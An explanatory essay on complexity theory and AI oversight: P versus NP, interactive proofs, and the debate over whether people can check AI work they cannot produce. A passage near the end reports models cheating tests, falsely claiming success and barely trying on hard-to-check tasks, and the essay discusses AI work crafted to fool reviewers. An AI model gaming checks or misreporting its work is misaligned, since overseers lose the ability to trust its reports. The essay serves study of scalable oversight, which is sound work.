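# Computational complexity and the checking of AI systems: when verification is easier than solving, and when it is not

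## Finding a solution and checking a solution

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Much of it grew out of the everyday observation that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute by reading its rows, columns and boxes, but solving the puzzle may take an evening. The P versus NP question is whether this difference is built into such problems or whether a fast method exists that nobody has found yet. Stephen Cook stated the question precisely in 1971, Leonid Levin reached it independently in 1973, and it is still open.

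The question matters for AI because people now get answers from systems that are better than they are at producing them. Several proposals for overseeing such systems depend on a person, or a weaker program, being able to check what a stronger system produces. Critics reply that checking one answer differs from checking the system that gives the answers, and that checking the system can be as hard as any search. Both sides use terms from complexity theory.

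### Input size and polynomial time

Complexity theorists study how fast running time grows with the length of the input, which is the number of symbols needed to write it down. For a number, that length is how many digits it has, not its value. A 100-digit number fits on two lines of print, but looking for a divisor by trying every candidate up to its square root takes up to 10⁵⁰ divisions.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Complexity theorists treat polynomial time as feasible. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use, yet the convention works well enough that theorists have kept it.

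P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The algorithm must give the right answer on every input and run in polynomial time even in the worst case, meaning on the inputs that take it longest.

### One formula, checked by hand

The standard example of a problem that looks hard to solve and easy to check is 3-SAT. It concerns variables that can each be true or false. A clause joins three of them, with or without a "not", by the word "or", and a formula demands that all its clauses hold at once. Here is a small one:

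(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and (not B or not C or not D) and (not A or not B or D)

The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes the whole formula true. The answer here is yes, because the formula is true when A and C are true and B and D are false. The first clause holds because A is true, the second because C is true, and the last two because B is false. Making all four variables true fails, because the third clause is true only if at least one of B, C and D is false.

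Four variables allow 16 assignments, few enough to check by hand, and nine of them satisfy this formula. Twenty variables allow 1,048,576, which a laptop can check quickly. A hundred variables allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking a single assignment becomes only slightly harder as variables are added. Even a formula that contained every possible clause on 100 variables would have only about 1.3 million clauses to check. SAT solvers avoid most of the search on many formulas that come up in practice, but nobody knows a method that runs in polynomial time on every formula.

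The satisfying assignment is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers all have such certificates. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Under this definition, the checker never accepts a false "yes". If a formula has no solution, for example, no assignment will pass the test. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem in polynomial time does not need the certificate.

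Nobody has found a form of evidence for "no" answers that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. A small formula can be checked with a table of all possible assignments. For example, three variables can form eight different clauses that use all three, one for each pattern of "not". A formula made of all eight clauses has no solution, because each of the eight possible assignments makes exactly one clause false, and a table with eight rows proves this. For a formula with 100 variables, the same kind of table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, although many unsatisfiable formulas have shorter refutations.

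The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. One example is deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Problems in coNP typically have the form "is this true for all x?", whereas problems in NP have the form "is there an x for which this is true?"

Some "for all" claims do have short certificates. Calling a number prime is a claim about every smaller number, because it means that none above 1 divides it. But mathematicians have known since the mid-1970s that primality is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur proved that it is in P, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. The certificates came from a theorem about primes that took effort to find, so how a problem is classified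 partly reflects what people have discovered so far.

### Reductions and NP-completeness

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a group called a clique. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

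The clique problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which can be shown by a reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another. A 3-SAT formula with 300 clauses becomes a drawing with 900 points, one for each of the three terms in each clause. A line joins two points if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "A" and "not A" would. A clique of 300 contains exactly one point from each clause, with no contradictions, so making those terms true satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one term true in every clause, and choosing one true term from each clause gives a clique of 300. (In the four-clause formula above, A, C, "not B" and "not B" again would form a clique of four.) A fast method for finding cliques would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

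By Cook's theorem of 1971, every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability and, with a little more work, to 3-SAT. Any checker for an NP problem is a program that runs for a polynomial number of steps, so a formula can describe its run. The variables represent the unknown certificate and the state of the machine at each step. The clauses require every step to follow from the one before and the last step to be "accept". The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some certificate passes the check.

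A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Computational Complexity reports that there are now tens of thousands of these equivalent problems, including colouring a map with three colours. A polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

### A tour of Sweden

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. In the yes-or-no version, the question is whether there is a round trip no longer than a given limit. A large instance that researchers worked on between 2001 and 2004 shows the practical difference between establishing that there is a trip within the limit and establishing that all trips exceed it.

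The list covers all 24,978 cities, towns and villages in Sweden and was drawn from a US government database in July 2001, according to the University of Waterloo's *24,978 Cities in Sweden*. The number of possible round trips through them has about 99,000 digits.

Good tours came quickly. The University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log* opens in August 2001 with a tour of 855,683 units, which took about five days to find on one processor. Further improvements were small. The best length fell to 855,610 by the end of September 2001 and to 855,602 on 16 March 2003. Two days later Keld Helsgaun used a new variant of his search program to find a tour of 855,597 units, or roughly 72,500 kilometres according to the university's *Optimal Tour of Sweden*. The places and the tour are available from the university's *Sweden Data Sets* (2004), so anyone can confirm the length by adding up 24,978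 distances.

Inspecting the tour alone cannot establish that it is the shortest, because that depends on the length of every other tour. The research team therefore used a program called Concorde to compute a lower bound on the length of any tour. They first replaced the problem with a looser one, a linear program, which also permits impossible itineraries such as half of one road plus half of another. Since the linear program allows every real tour, its minimum cannot exceed the length of the shortest one. The team then tightened the bound by adding cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real tour satisfies and the current impossible itinerary violates.

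This gave a bound of 855,391.17, so no tour could be more than 0.0241 per cent shorter than Helsgaun's. When further cuts stopped helping, the team split the problem into cases, bounded each one separately, and split again any case that might still contain a shorter tour. By June 2003 they had ruled out any saving greater than 69 units, but ruling out smaller savings took most of another year.

The fifth and last run went through 167,263 subproblems and ended in January 2004 with none left open, according to the University of Waterloo's account of the computation. The team then spent until May checking the 14,827,429 cutting planes used in the proof. According to the log, they established that the tour was optimal on 20 May 2004, fourteen months after Helsgaun found it, and the total computation was equivalent to about 84.8 years on a single 2.8 GHz processor. Most of it ran on a cluster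 of 96 two-processor machines at Georgia Tech.

As soon as Helsgaun found the tour, it showed that a budget of 855,597 units was enough. Proving that 855,596 units was not enough took 85 processor-years. Others can check the resulting proof, but it is enormous, and nobody can promise a short one for the next map. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* cautions that the general problem is NP-complete and that solving one huge instance is different from solving them all. The article also recommends that routing software report a lower bound beside its plan, so that a dispatcher knows how much the plan might still be improved.

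### A ladder of classes

NP and coNP are near the bottom of a larger hierarchy of complexity classes. The higher classes matter for AI because some questions about systems that act over time, keep a memory or run arbitrary code seem to have answers that no short certificate can verify.

| Class | What it contains | A question of this kind about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time | Does this network label this one image "speed limit"? |
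| NP | Problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates | Does any image in a stated range make the network answer "speed limit"? |
| coNP | Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates | Is it true that no image in that range does so? |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes | Will a controller with a fixed memory ever reach a forbidden state, if it runs for as long as one likes? |
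| EXPSPACE | Problems that an algorithm solves with an exponential amount of memory | Is there one fixed list of commands, sent without any feedback, that shuts the system down safely from every state it might be in? |
| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm solves correctly on all inputs, whatever time it has | Will an arbitrary program with unlimited memory ever take a forbidden action? |

The controller in the PSPACE row shows why certificates run out. With 100 bits of memory it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and it may wander through a large share of them before it reaches the forbidden one. A written record of that path would be far too long to read. A checker who replays the run, on the other hand, needs to store only the current state and a step counter, so the task takes little memory and a great deal of time. (A checker who can put questions to a stronger prover, instead of reading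 a fixed certificate, can confirm true claims even at this level.)

The EXPSPACE question is harder because the operators do not know which state the system is in. In general, the obvious method tracks every state that remains possible after each command. This takes one bit per state, or 2¹⁰⁰ bits for a system with 100 bits of memory. Undecidability arises when the memory has no limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program takes a forbidden action only just before stopping, predicting whether it will take that action means predicting whether it will stop, so no algorithm can do that for every program either.

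### What is proved and what is only believed

Each class from P up to EXPSPACE contains the ones below it, except that NP and coNP are on the same level and neither is known to contain the other. Some problems in EXPSPACE provably lie outside PSPACE, because a machine with much more memory can simulate every machine with less and give the opposite answer. A similar argument shows that some problems, such as perfect play in a version of chess on an n × n board, need exponential time and so are not in P. The halting problem provably lies outside all of these classes.

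Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, that NP differs from coNP, or even that P differs from PSPACE. The conjecture that NP ≠ coNP is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, then coNP would equal them both, so a proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove P ≠ NP, but the reverse does not follow. Assuming that "for all" claims have no short certificates in general therefore means assuming more than P ≠ NP.

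Most researchers expect all these classes to differ. In three polls, Gasarch found that the share who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2001 to 83 per cent in 2011 and 88 per cent in 2018. The main reason is that no one has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem despite decades of trying, though this could reflect the limits of human ingenuity as much as the difficulty of the problems.

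AI systems have recently contributed many new ideas to theoretical computer science. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, several of them on famous questions in the field. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT that is stronger than P ≠ NP (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). P ≠ NP could still be true even if the hypothesis is false.

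On 23 November the same two companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both are sums of a huge number of products, but a known shortcut gives the determinant in polynomial time. In Anthropic's version, the theorem is that computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that outgrows every polynomial as the table gets larger.

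This leaves the original question open, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a limit on them need not limit an ordinary program. On the Swedish map, for example, a program looking for one affordable tour does not need to compute an algebraic expression that encodes every tour. When the proof appeared, Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a mathematical proof, had accepted it, but Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked it, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

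Experts draw different forecasts from the same events. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, responded to a further OpenAI claim to have proved a limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied. He had never expected such a result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. According to Root.cz's Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, he feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Fortnow, writing on 3 December, still believed that P ≠ NP and expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

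Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that OpenAI's matrix paper also contains a claim about general Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates that underlie ordinary computing. The claim is that detecting a duplicate in a list of n items needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that earlier bounds for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. The new claim was unconfirmed in early December. It would be a landmark if it holds, but proving P ≠ NP by way of circuits would need a far stronger bound, one that outgrows n², n³ and every other power of n.

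Resolving P versus NP would also settle less about practice than people tend to suppose. As *Computational Complexity* points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while solvers and neural networks still handle the cases people care about.

### Three questions about an AI system

Arguments about checking AI often slide between three questions that belong in different places on the ladder.

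The question *Is this output right?* concerns a single answer, and it is easy to answer when a fast test exists. For example, anyone can measure a delivery route or multiply out a proposed factorisation. Many outputs have no such test. "This is the shortest route" describes one output but is also a claim about every other route. "This is sound legal advice" is not a mathematical claim until someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do.

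When the question is whether a system fails on any input, the certificate is a counterexample, meaning an input on which the system violates its specification. The checker runs the system once on that input and compares the result with the specification. If both steps are fast, the question is in NP. The check works regardless of who found the input, how they found it, or whether they are honest. Finding the input may still be infeasible. Suppose a system reads 100 on/off switches and fails on exactly one combination of settings. A billion random tests would have less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding it.

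Showing that a program never fails means accounting for every input, and if the input is 100 true-or-false values, a billion clean runs leave almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings untested. For any 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, one can write a short program that reads 100 such values and misbehaves exactly when they satisfy the formula. The program never fails exactly when the formula has no solution. The same construction works for any number of variables. So if some form of evidence were short and quick to check for every safe program of this kind, it would give a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula. Because all of coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, NP would then equal coNP, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

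Particular systems can still have short proofs. If the last line of a program replaces any speed above 30 with 30, a reader of that line knows that the program never outputs 31, whatever the rest of the code does. Designers can aim for programs like that. But nobody knows how to guarantee that an arbitrary safe system has a short proof of its safety.

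## The view that people can check what they cannot produce

An overseer may not need proof that an AI system never fails. Several researchers propose that people instead judge each piece of the system's work, reward what is good and discard the rest. They would apply this especially to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI systems would do most of the research, and people would mostly evaluate it.

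Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended the idea in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Christiano read Yudkowsky as claiming that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research, and thought this was probably wrong. He wrote that in practical research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

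### The argument in four steps

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, gave a longer defence in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging a piece of work takes less effort and skill than producing it.
2. An overseer can therefore judge work that they could not have produced, especially with an AI assistant to help.
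3. Developers can train a system on these judgements, so that it learns to produce work that deserves approval.
4. People can therefore get good work from a system more capable than they are, as long as they discard whatever they cannot evaluate.

Leike supports the first step partly with the belief that P ≠ NP and partly with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it.

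Leike also gives figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of the decisions to accept or reject. That is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which might be a poor one. Leike partly concedes this, claiming only that the figures support his principle for the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

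The second step of the argument requires checking to be easy enough for the overseer, not just easier than producing the work. If a piece of work takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 to check, checking takes a tenth of the time, but an overseer with 12 hours to spare still cannot finish it.

Leike hopes that AI assistants will make up the shortfall. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the subtle bugs. But a second model could supply a certificate of failure by pointing to a possible bug, which a person can confirm much more easily than they could have found it.

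He adds that if people who doubt the principle are right and nobody can evaluate alignment research, a human who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else to use the solution.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, uses the same asymmetry to predict which tasks AI systems will master. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he proposes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. It works only if something can score the answers. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

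- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

These conditions require more than membership in NP, because a polynomial-time check may still take a month and may return only a yes or a no.

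Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has worked on problems like this. Anyone can check that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon. As with the tour of Sweden, a better arrangement might still exist, but a system can keep improving its score for a long time even if the smallest possible size is unknown.

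Wei does not claim that every task is easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise, checking each new answer takes almost no time. The work of checking then includes writing a correct key or set of tests.

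His evidence for the law is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks that failed his first four conditions would have struggled to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The law also predicts success only at what the check measures. If the tests for a program never look for security holes, training a system to pass them does not train it to avoid such holes.

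### Wentworth's halting example

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the first step. He argues that people who think about P versus NP get their intuition from problems in NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would support only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". That leaves open how many of the tasks people care about are easy to verify.

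He then gives a task for which checking is harder than producing. A program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial to write, since a single instruction to print "hello" is enough, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

This refutes the slogan as a general law. But the comparison is uneven, as several commenters noticed, because the writer has to produce only one program of their choice, while the checker must handle every program that anyone could write. A checker who only had to judge the "hello" program would have no trouble either.

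The program's writer could also help by stating how many steps it takes to halt. The newsletter Computer Things points out that this number is evidence that the program halts, because the checker can run it for that many steps and see whether it stops. The number may be extremely large, so this does not put the halting problem in NP, but a client could reasonably refuse any program that takes that long.

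A comment on Wentworth's post gives a more modest example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to tell that the result is the product of exactly two primes without factoring it. But if the person who made the number supplies the two factors, the checker can multiply them and confirm that each is prime.

Leike's own exceptions are similar. He accepts that encrypting a picture of a dog is easy but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very difficult. Here too the producer has information that would make the check easy, in this case the key. So these examples are a problem for an overseer only if the producer cannot or will not share that information.

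Another commenter defended P ≠ NP by arguing that, for any yes-or-no problem, checking can never be harder than solving if the checker decides what counts as a proof, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the solver's algorithm. This is correct, but it is of little help to an overseer who lacks the system's algorithm or its computing power. Such an overseer needs problems that take much less computation to check than to solve, and the argument does not identify them.

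### Sending work back

Christiano replied in the comments that most people's intuitions come from everyday experience rather than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the request with a twelve-inch pile. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, confirming the height takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the client can simply ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone might answer a request for a halting program with one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The client can say "try again" without settling whether that program halts.

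An overseer who accepts only claims they can confirm aims to be sound, which means never accepting a false claim. They give up completeness, because they also reject some true claims. The halting theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, accepts every halting program and rejects all others, but it allows a cautious checker that accepts only programs without loops or functions that call themselves.

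Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the difficulty. Checking becomes hard when the checker must allow for every possible input, especially when an adversary is looking for inputs that will fool them. Overseers can protect themselves by asking for another attempt when they know they are unsure, but an adversary will try to produce work that they feel sure about. He added that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

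Christiano replied that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to write papers under that rule either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching bad work was enough for delegating work to AI. That is plausible when one mistake does limited damage and the overseer can respond to those they catch, but much less reassuring when a single undetected failure would be a disaster.

### Choosing a refrigerator

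Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this one. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers do not notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

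In the comments he gives the example of buying a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values. Putting that question in NP would require a fast test for evidence that a given refrigerator is the best, and he has no idea how to write one. A mathematical proof would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

Another commenter objected that this example has nothing to do with complexity. The number of satisfying assignments of a formula is probably hard to verify, but anyone can describe a slow way to find it, which is to try every assignment and count. Nobody can describe any method, however slow, for finding the refrigerator that best fits someone's values, because the problem lacks a specification, which more computing power would not supply. If someone wrote a function that quickly scored each refrigerator, the problem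 would be in P, since a shopper could score every model and take the highest.

Sending work back helps a little. The shopper can refuse any refrigerator that comes without figures for volume, noise and energy use, and can check some of those figures at home. No seller can provide evidence that a model fits the shopper's values best. But shoppers only need a model that is worth the money, and hardly any of them could build a better one. The example therefore shows that verification can be hard and still be easier than generation.

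Leike and Wentworth agree that buyers cannot easily check some goods, but they disagree about how common such goods are. Leike notes that nutritional supplements often lack the benefits and ingredients their makers claim, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out. He treats supplements as an exception, while Wentworth thinks most goods are like them. Wentworth thinks the question can be tested, but says this would take a lot of work because it would mean researching many different products in depth.

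### Auditing a contractor's code

In Wentworth's other example, a company hires a contractor to build part of an app and receives a large amount of C code. The company wants to know whether the code does what it should and whether it has any security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove that a program meets a specification, are supposed to answer both questions. Wentworth argues that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would be suspicious of the tools' assumptions.

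A security hole has a clear certificate, an attack that works, whereas a refrigerator's unsuitability does not. Christiano had relied on this feature of security holes in the earlier exchange. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that was still hard to confirm after it had been pointed out.

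Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any was very weak evidence. Christiano answered that people could look for examples that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Also, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by attacking the system, even if nobody else follows their reasoning. Christiano has the better argument on this point, because a successful attack does not depend on anyone's judgement.

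There is no such test for a clean report. As another commenter pointed out, programmers can keep fixing the problems an AI assistant finds without ever having grounds to believe that none remain. Christiano accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but he argued that the company does not have to accept arbitrary software.

People often make checking easier by restricting what they accept. One commenter says that most websites do not let users post raw HTML because it is hard to tell whether a given piece of it is harmless. They offer a simpler notation such as Markdown, which makes it much easier to ensure that content is harmless. The company could likewise insist on short functions, a safer language or code that comes with proofs. Leike adds that if the company fears an AI system's code will do damage when it runs, it cannot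 test the code by running it, and rewriting the code from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

### When checking is enough

The case for oversight by checking is strongest when someone has stated what counts as success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, from fuzzy ones, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

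One of these is combining evidence about whether an AI system is safe. Suppose that ten experiments would each miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten. All ten will miss it one time in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they share a single blind spot. A reviewer could check every experiment, find no mistakes, and still be wrong by a factor of a billion about the chance that all ten miss the flaw.

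Working out the criterion for a good solution can also take most of the effort. In the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), one participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what a good cipher must withstand. He also pointed out that nobody has proved AES secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher is still easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because the first commenter was counting the effort of developing the field's standards, while Christiano was counting the effort of applying them.

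In the same discussion, Leike noted that an overseer can safely reject many good proposals as long as they accept very few bad ones. An overseer who recognises only one good proposal in a hundred can ask the system for a hundred times as many. This works when proposals are easy to generate and the overseer can check some of the good ones. It does not help with Wei's diet, where every proposal needs years of evidence, or when the overseer cannot understand any of the useful answers.

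Finally, a bad answer may be easy to disguise. Wentworth argued in that discussion that training a system to produce research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Only a small fraction of the documents that look good are also correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. Another commenter gave a hypothetical example in which 2²⁰⁰ proposals are convincing and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, so a convincing proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

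Christiano objected that the same count would apply to proposals by human researchers, and that its result barely depends on how clever the reviewer is. Training does not make every convincing document equally likely, so counting them cannot give the real odds. He thought that fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short, but that good work quickly becomes easier as reviews get longer and informed critics join in. Wentworth replied that human authors can inspect their own reasoning, and that an AI system could fake a line of reasoning that people find easy to follow.

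Recent models give some support to the worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed, which they would not know for an open research question. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, though this is an impression from use and not a measurement. Training on human approval could make matters worse, because it discourages only the errors that reviewers catch.

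Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at producing them. For the assistance to help, the AI assistants must report the flaws they find, and people must be able to tell real flaws from invented ones.

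## Protocols that let a weak checker question a stronger system

A checker that can ask questions, some of them chosen at random, can confirm far more than one that only reads the evidence it is given. Complexity theorists call this exchange between a checker and a prover an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The checker runs in polynomial time and makes random choices that the prover cannot predict. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and any prover must have at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

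The checker needs random coin flips because, if the prover could predict every question, it could write down all its answers beforehand, and the exchange would amount to an ordinary certificate.

### Counting solutions by sum-check

The best-known tool of this kind is the sum-check protocol, by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It lets a prover convince a checker that a very long sum has a certain value. One such sum counts the assignments that satisfy a formula.

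If x and y stand for the truth values of A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula "A or B" is true and 0 when it is false. Its values on the four assignments add up to 3, the number of satisfying assignments. The prover claims this total. Both parties calculate modulo 101, meaning they divide every result by 101 and keep the remainder.

1. The prover adds up the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 + 2 = 3, and sees that this matches the claim.
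2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. At that point the prover's polynomial has the value 6.
3. The prover puts x = 5 into the original polynomial and sends what remains, 5 − 4y. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6, which matches again.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7. The last polynomial gives −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The checker works out the original polynomial at x = 5, y = 7, also gets 78, and accepts.

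Suppose a dishonest prover claims a total of 4. It has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. This line meets the true one, x + 1, only at x = 0. When the checker picks x = 5, the prover is committed to the value 11, but the true value is 6. It must then send another false line, such as y + 5, which meets the true line only at y = 0. At y = 7 the false line gives 12, the checker's own calculation gives 78, and the checker rejects. The prover avoids detection only if, in one of the two rounds, the checker picks the point where the false and true lines meet. The probability of this is at most 2/101.

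This probability is the protocol's soundness error. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a general upper bound of nd/p, where n is the number of variables, d is the maximum degree in each, and p is the number of values the checker can choose from. The bound holds because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. The checker must therefore reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise a prover could send one with false values at 0 and 1 and true values at the other 99 points, and would escape detection 98 per cent of the time.

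For a formula with 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the prover sends only 100 short polynomials, and the checker evaluates the original polynomial once. If the formula has 400 clauses and the parties use a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the chance that the checker accepts a false total is below one in 10²⁵. The prover can use this protocol to show that the total is 0, which means the formula has no solution. Nobody knows a short certificate for that claim in general. The exchange convinces only someone who trusts that the checker's questions were random, so a written record of it proves nothing to a third party.

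Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. The result, IP = PSPACE, means that a randomized polynomial-time checker can settle these problems, and no others, by questioning one powerful prover. The limit holds because an algorithm with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation one at a time and calculate the prover's best chance of convincing the checker.

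Two things keep this result from applying directly to AI oversight. The prover may need exponential time, since even its first message can summarise 2¹⁰⁰ values. The checker also needs a formula it can evaluate at numbers that are not truth values, as it did in the example with "A or B" at 5 and 7. A lawyer cannot assess a contract in which one condition is true to degree 7. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE fails once the computation may consult a black box, meaning a source of answers, such as human judgement, whose workings the checker cannot inspect.

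### Two debaters and a judge

Adding a second prover avoids the black box problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and the game is zero-sum.

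In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, in which each statement should be the best available reply to the one before, so the judge never sees a full list of points for and against each place.

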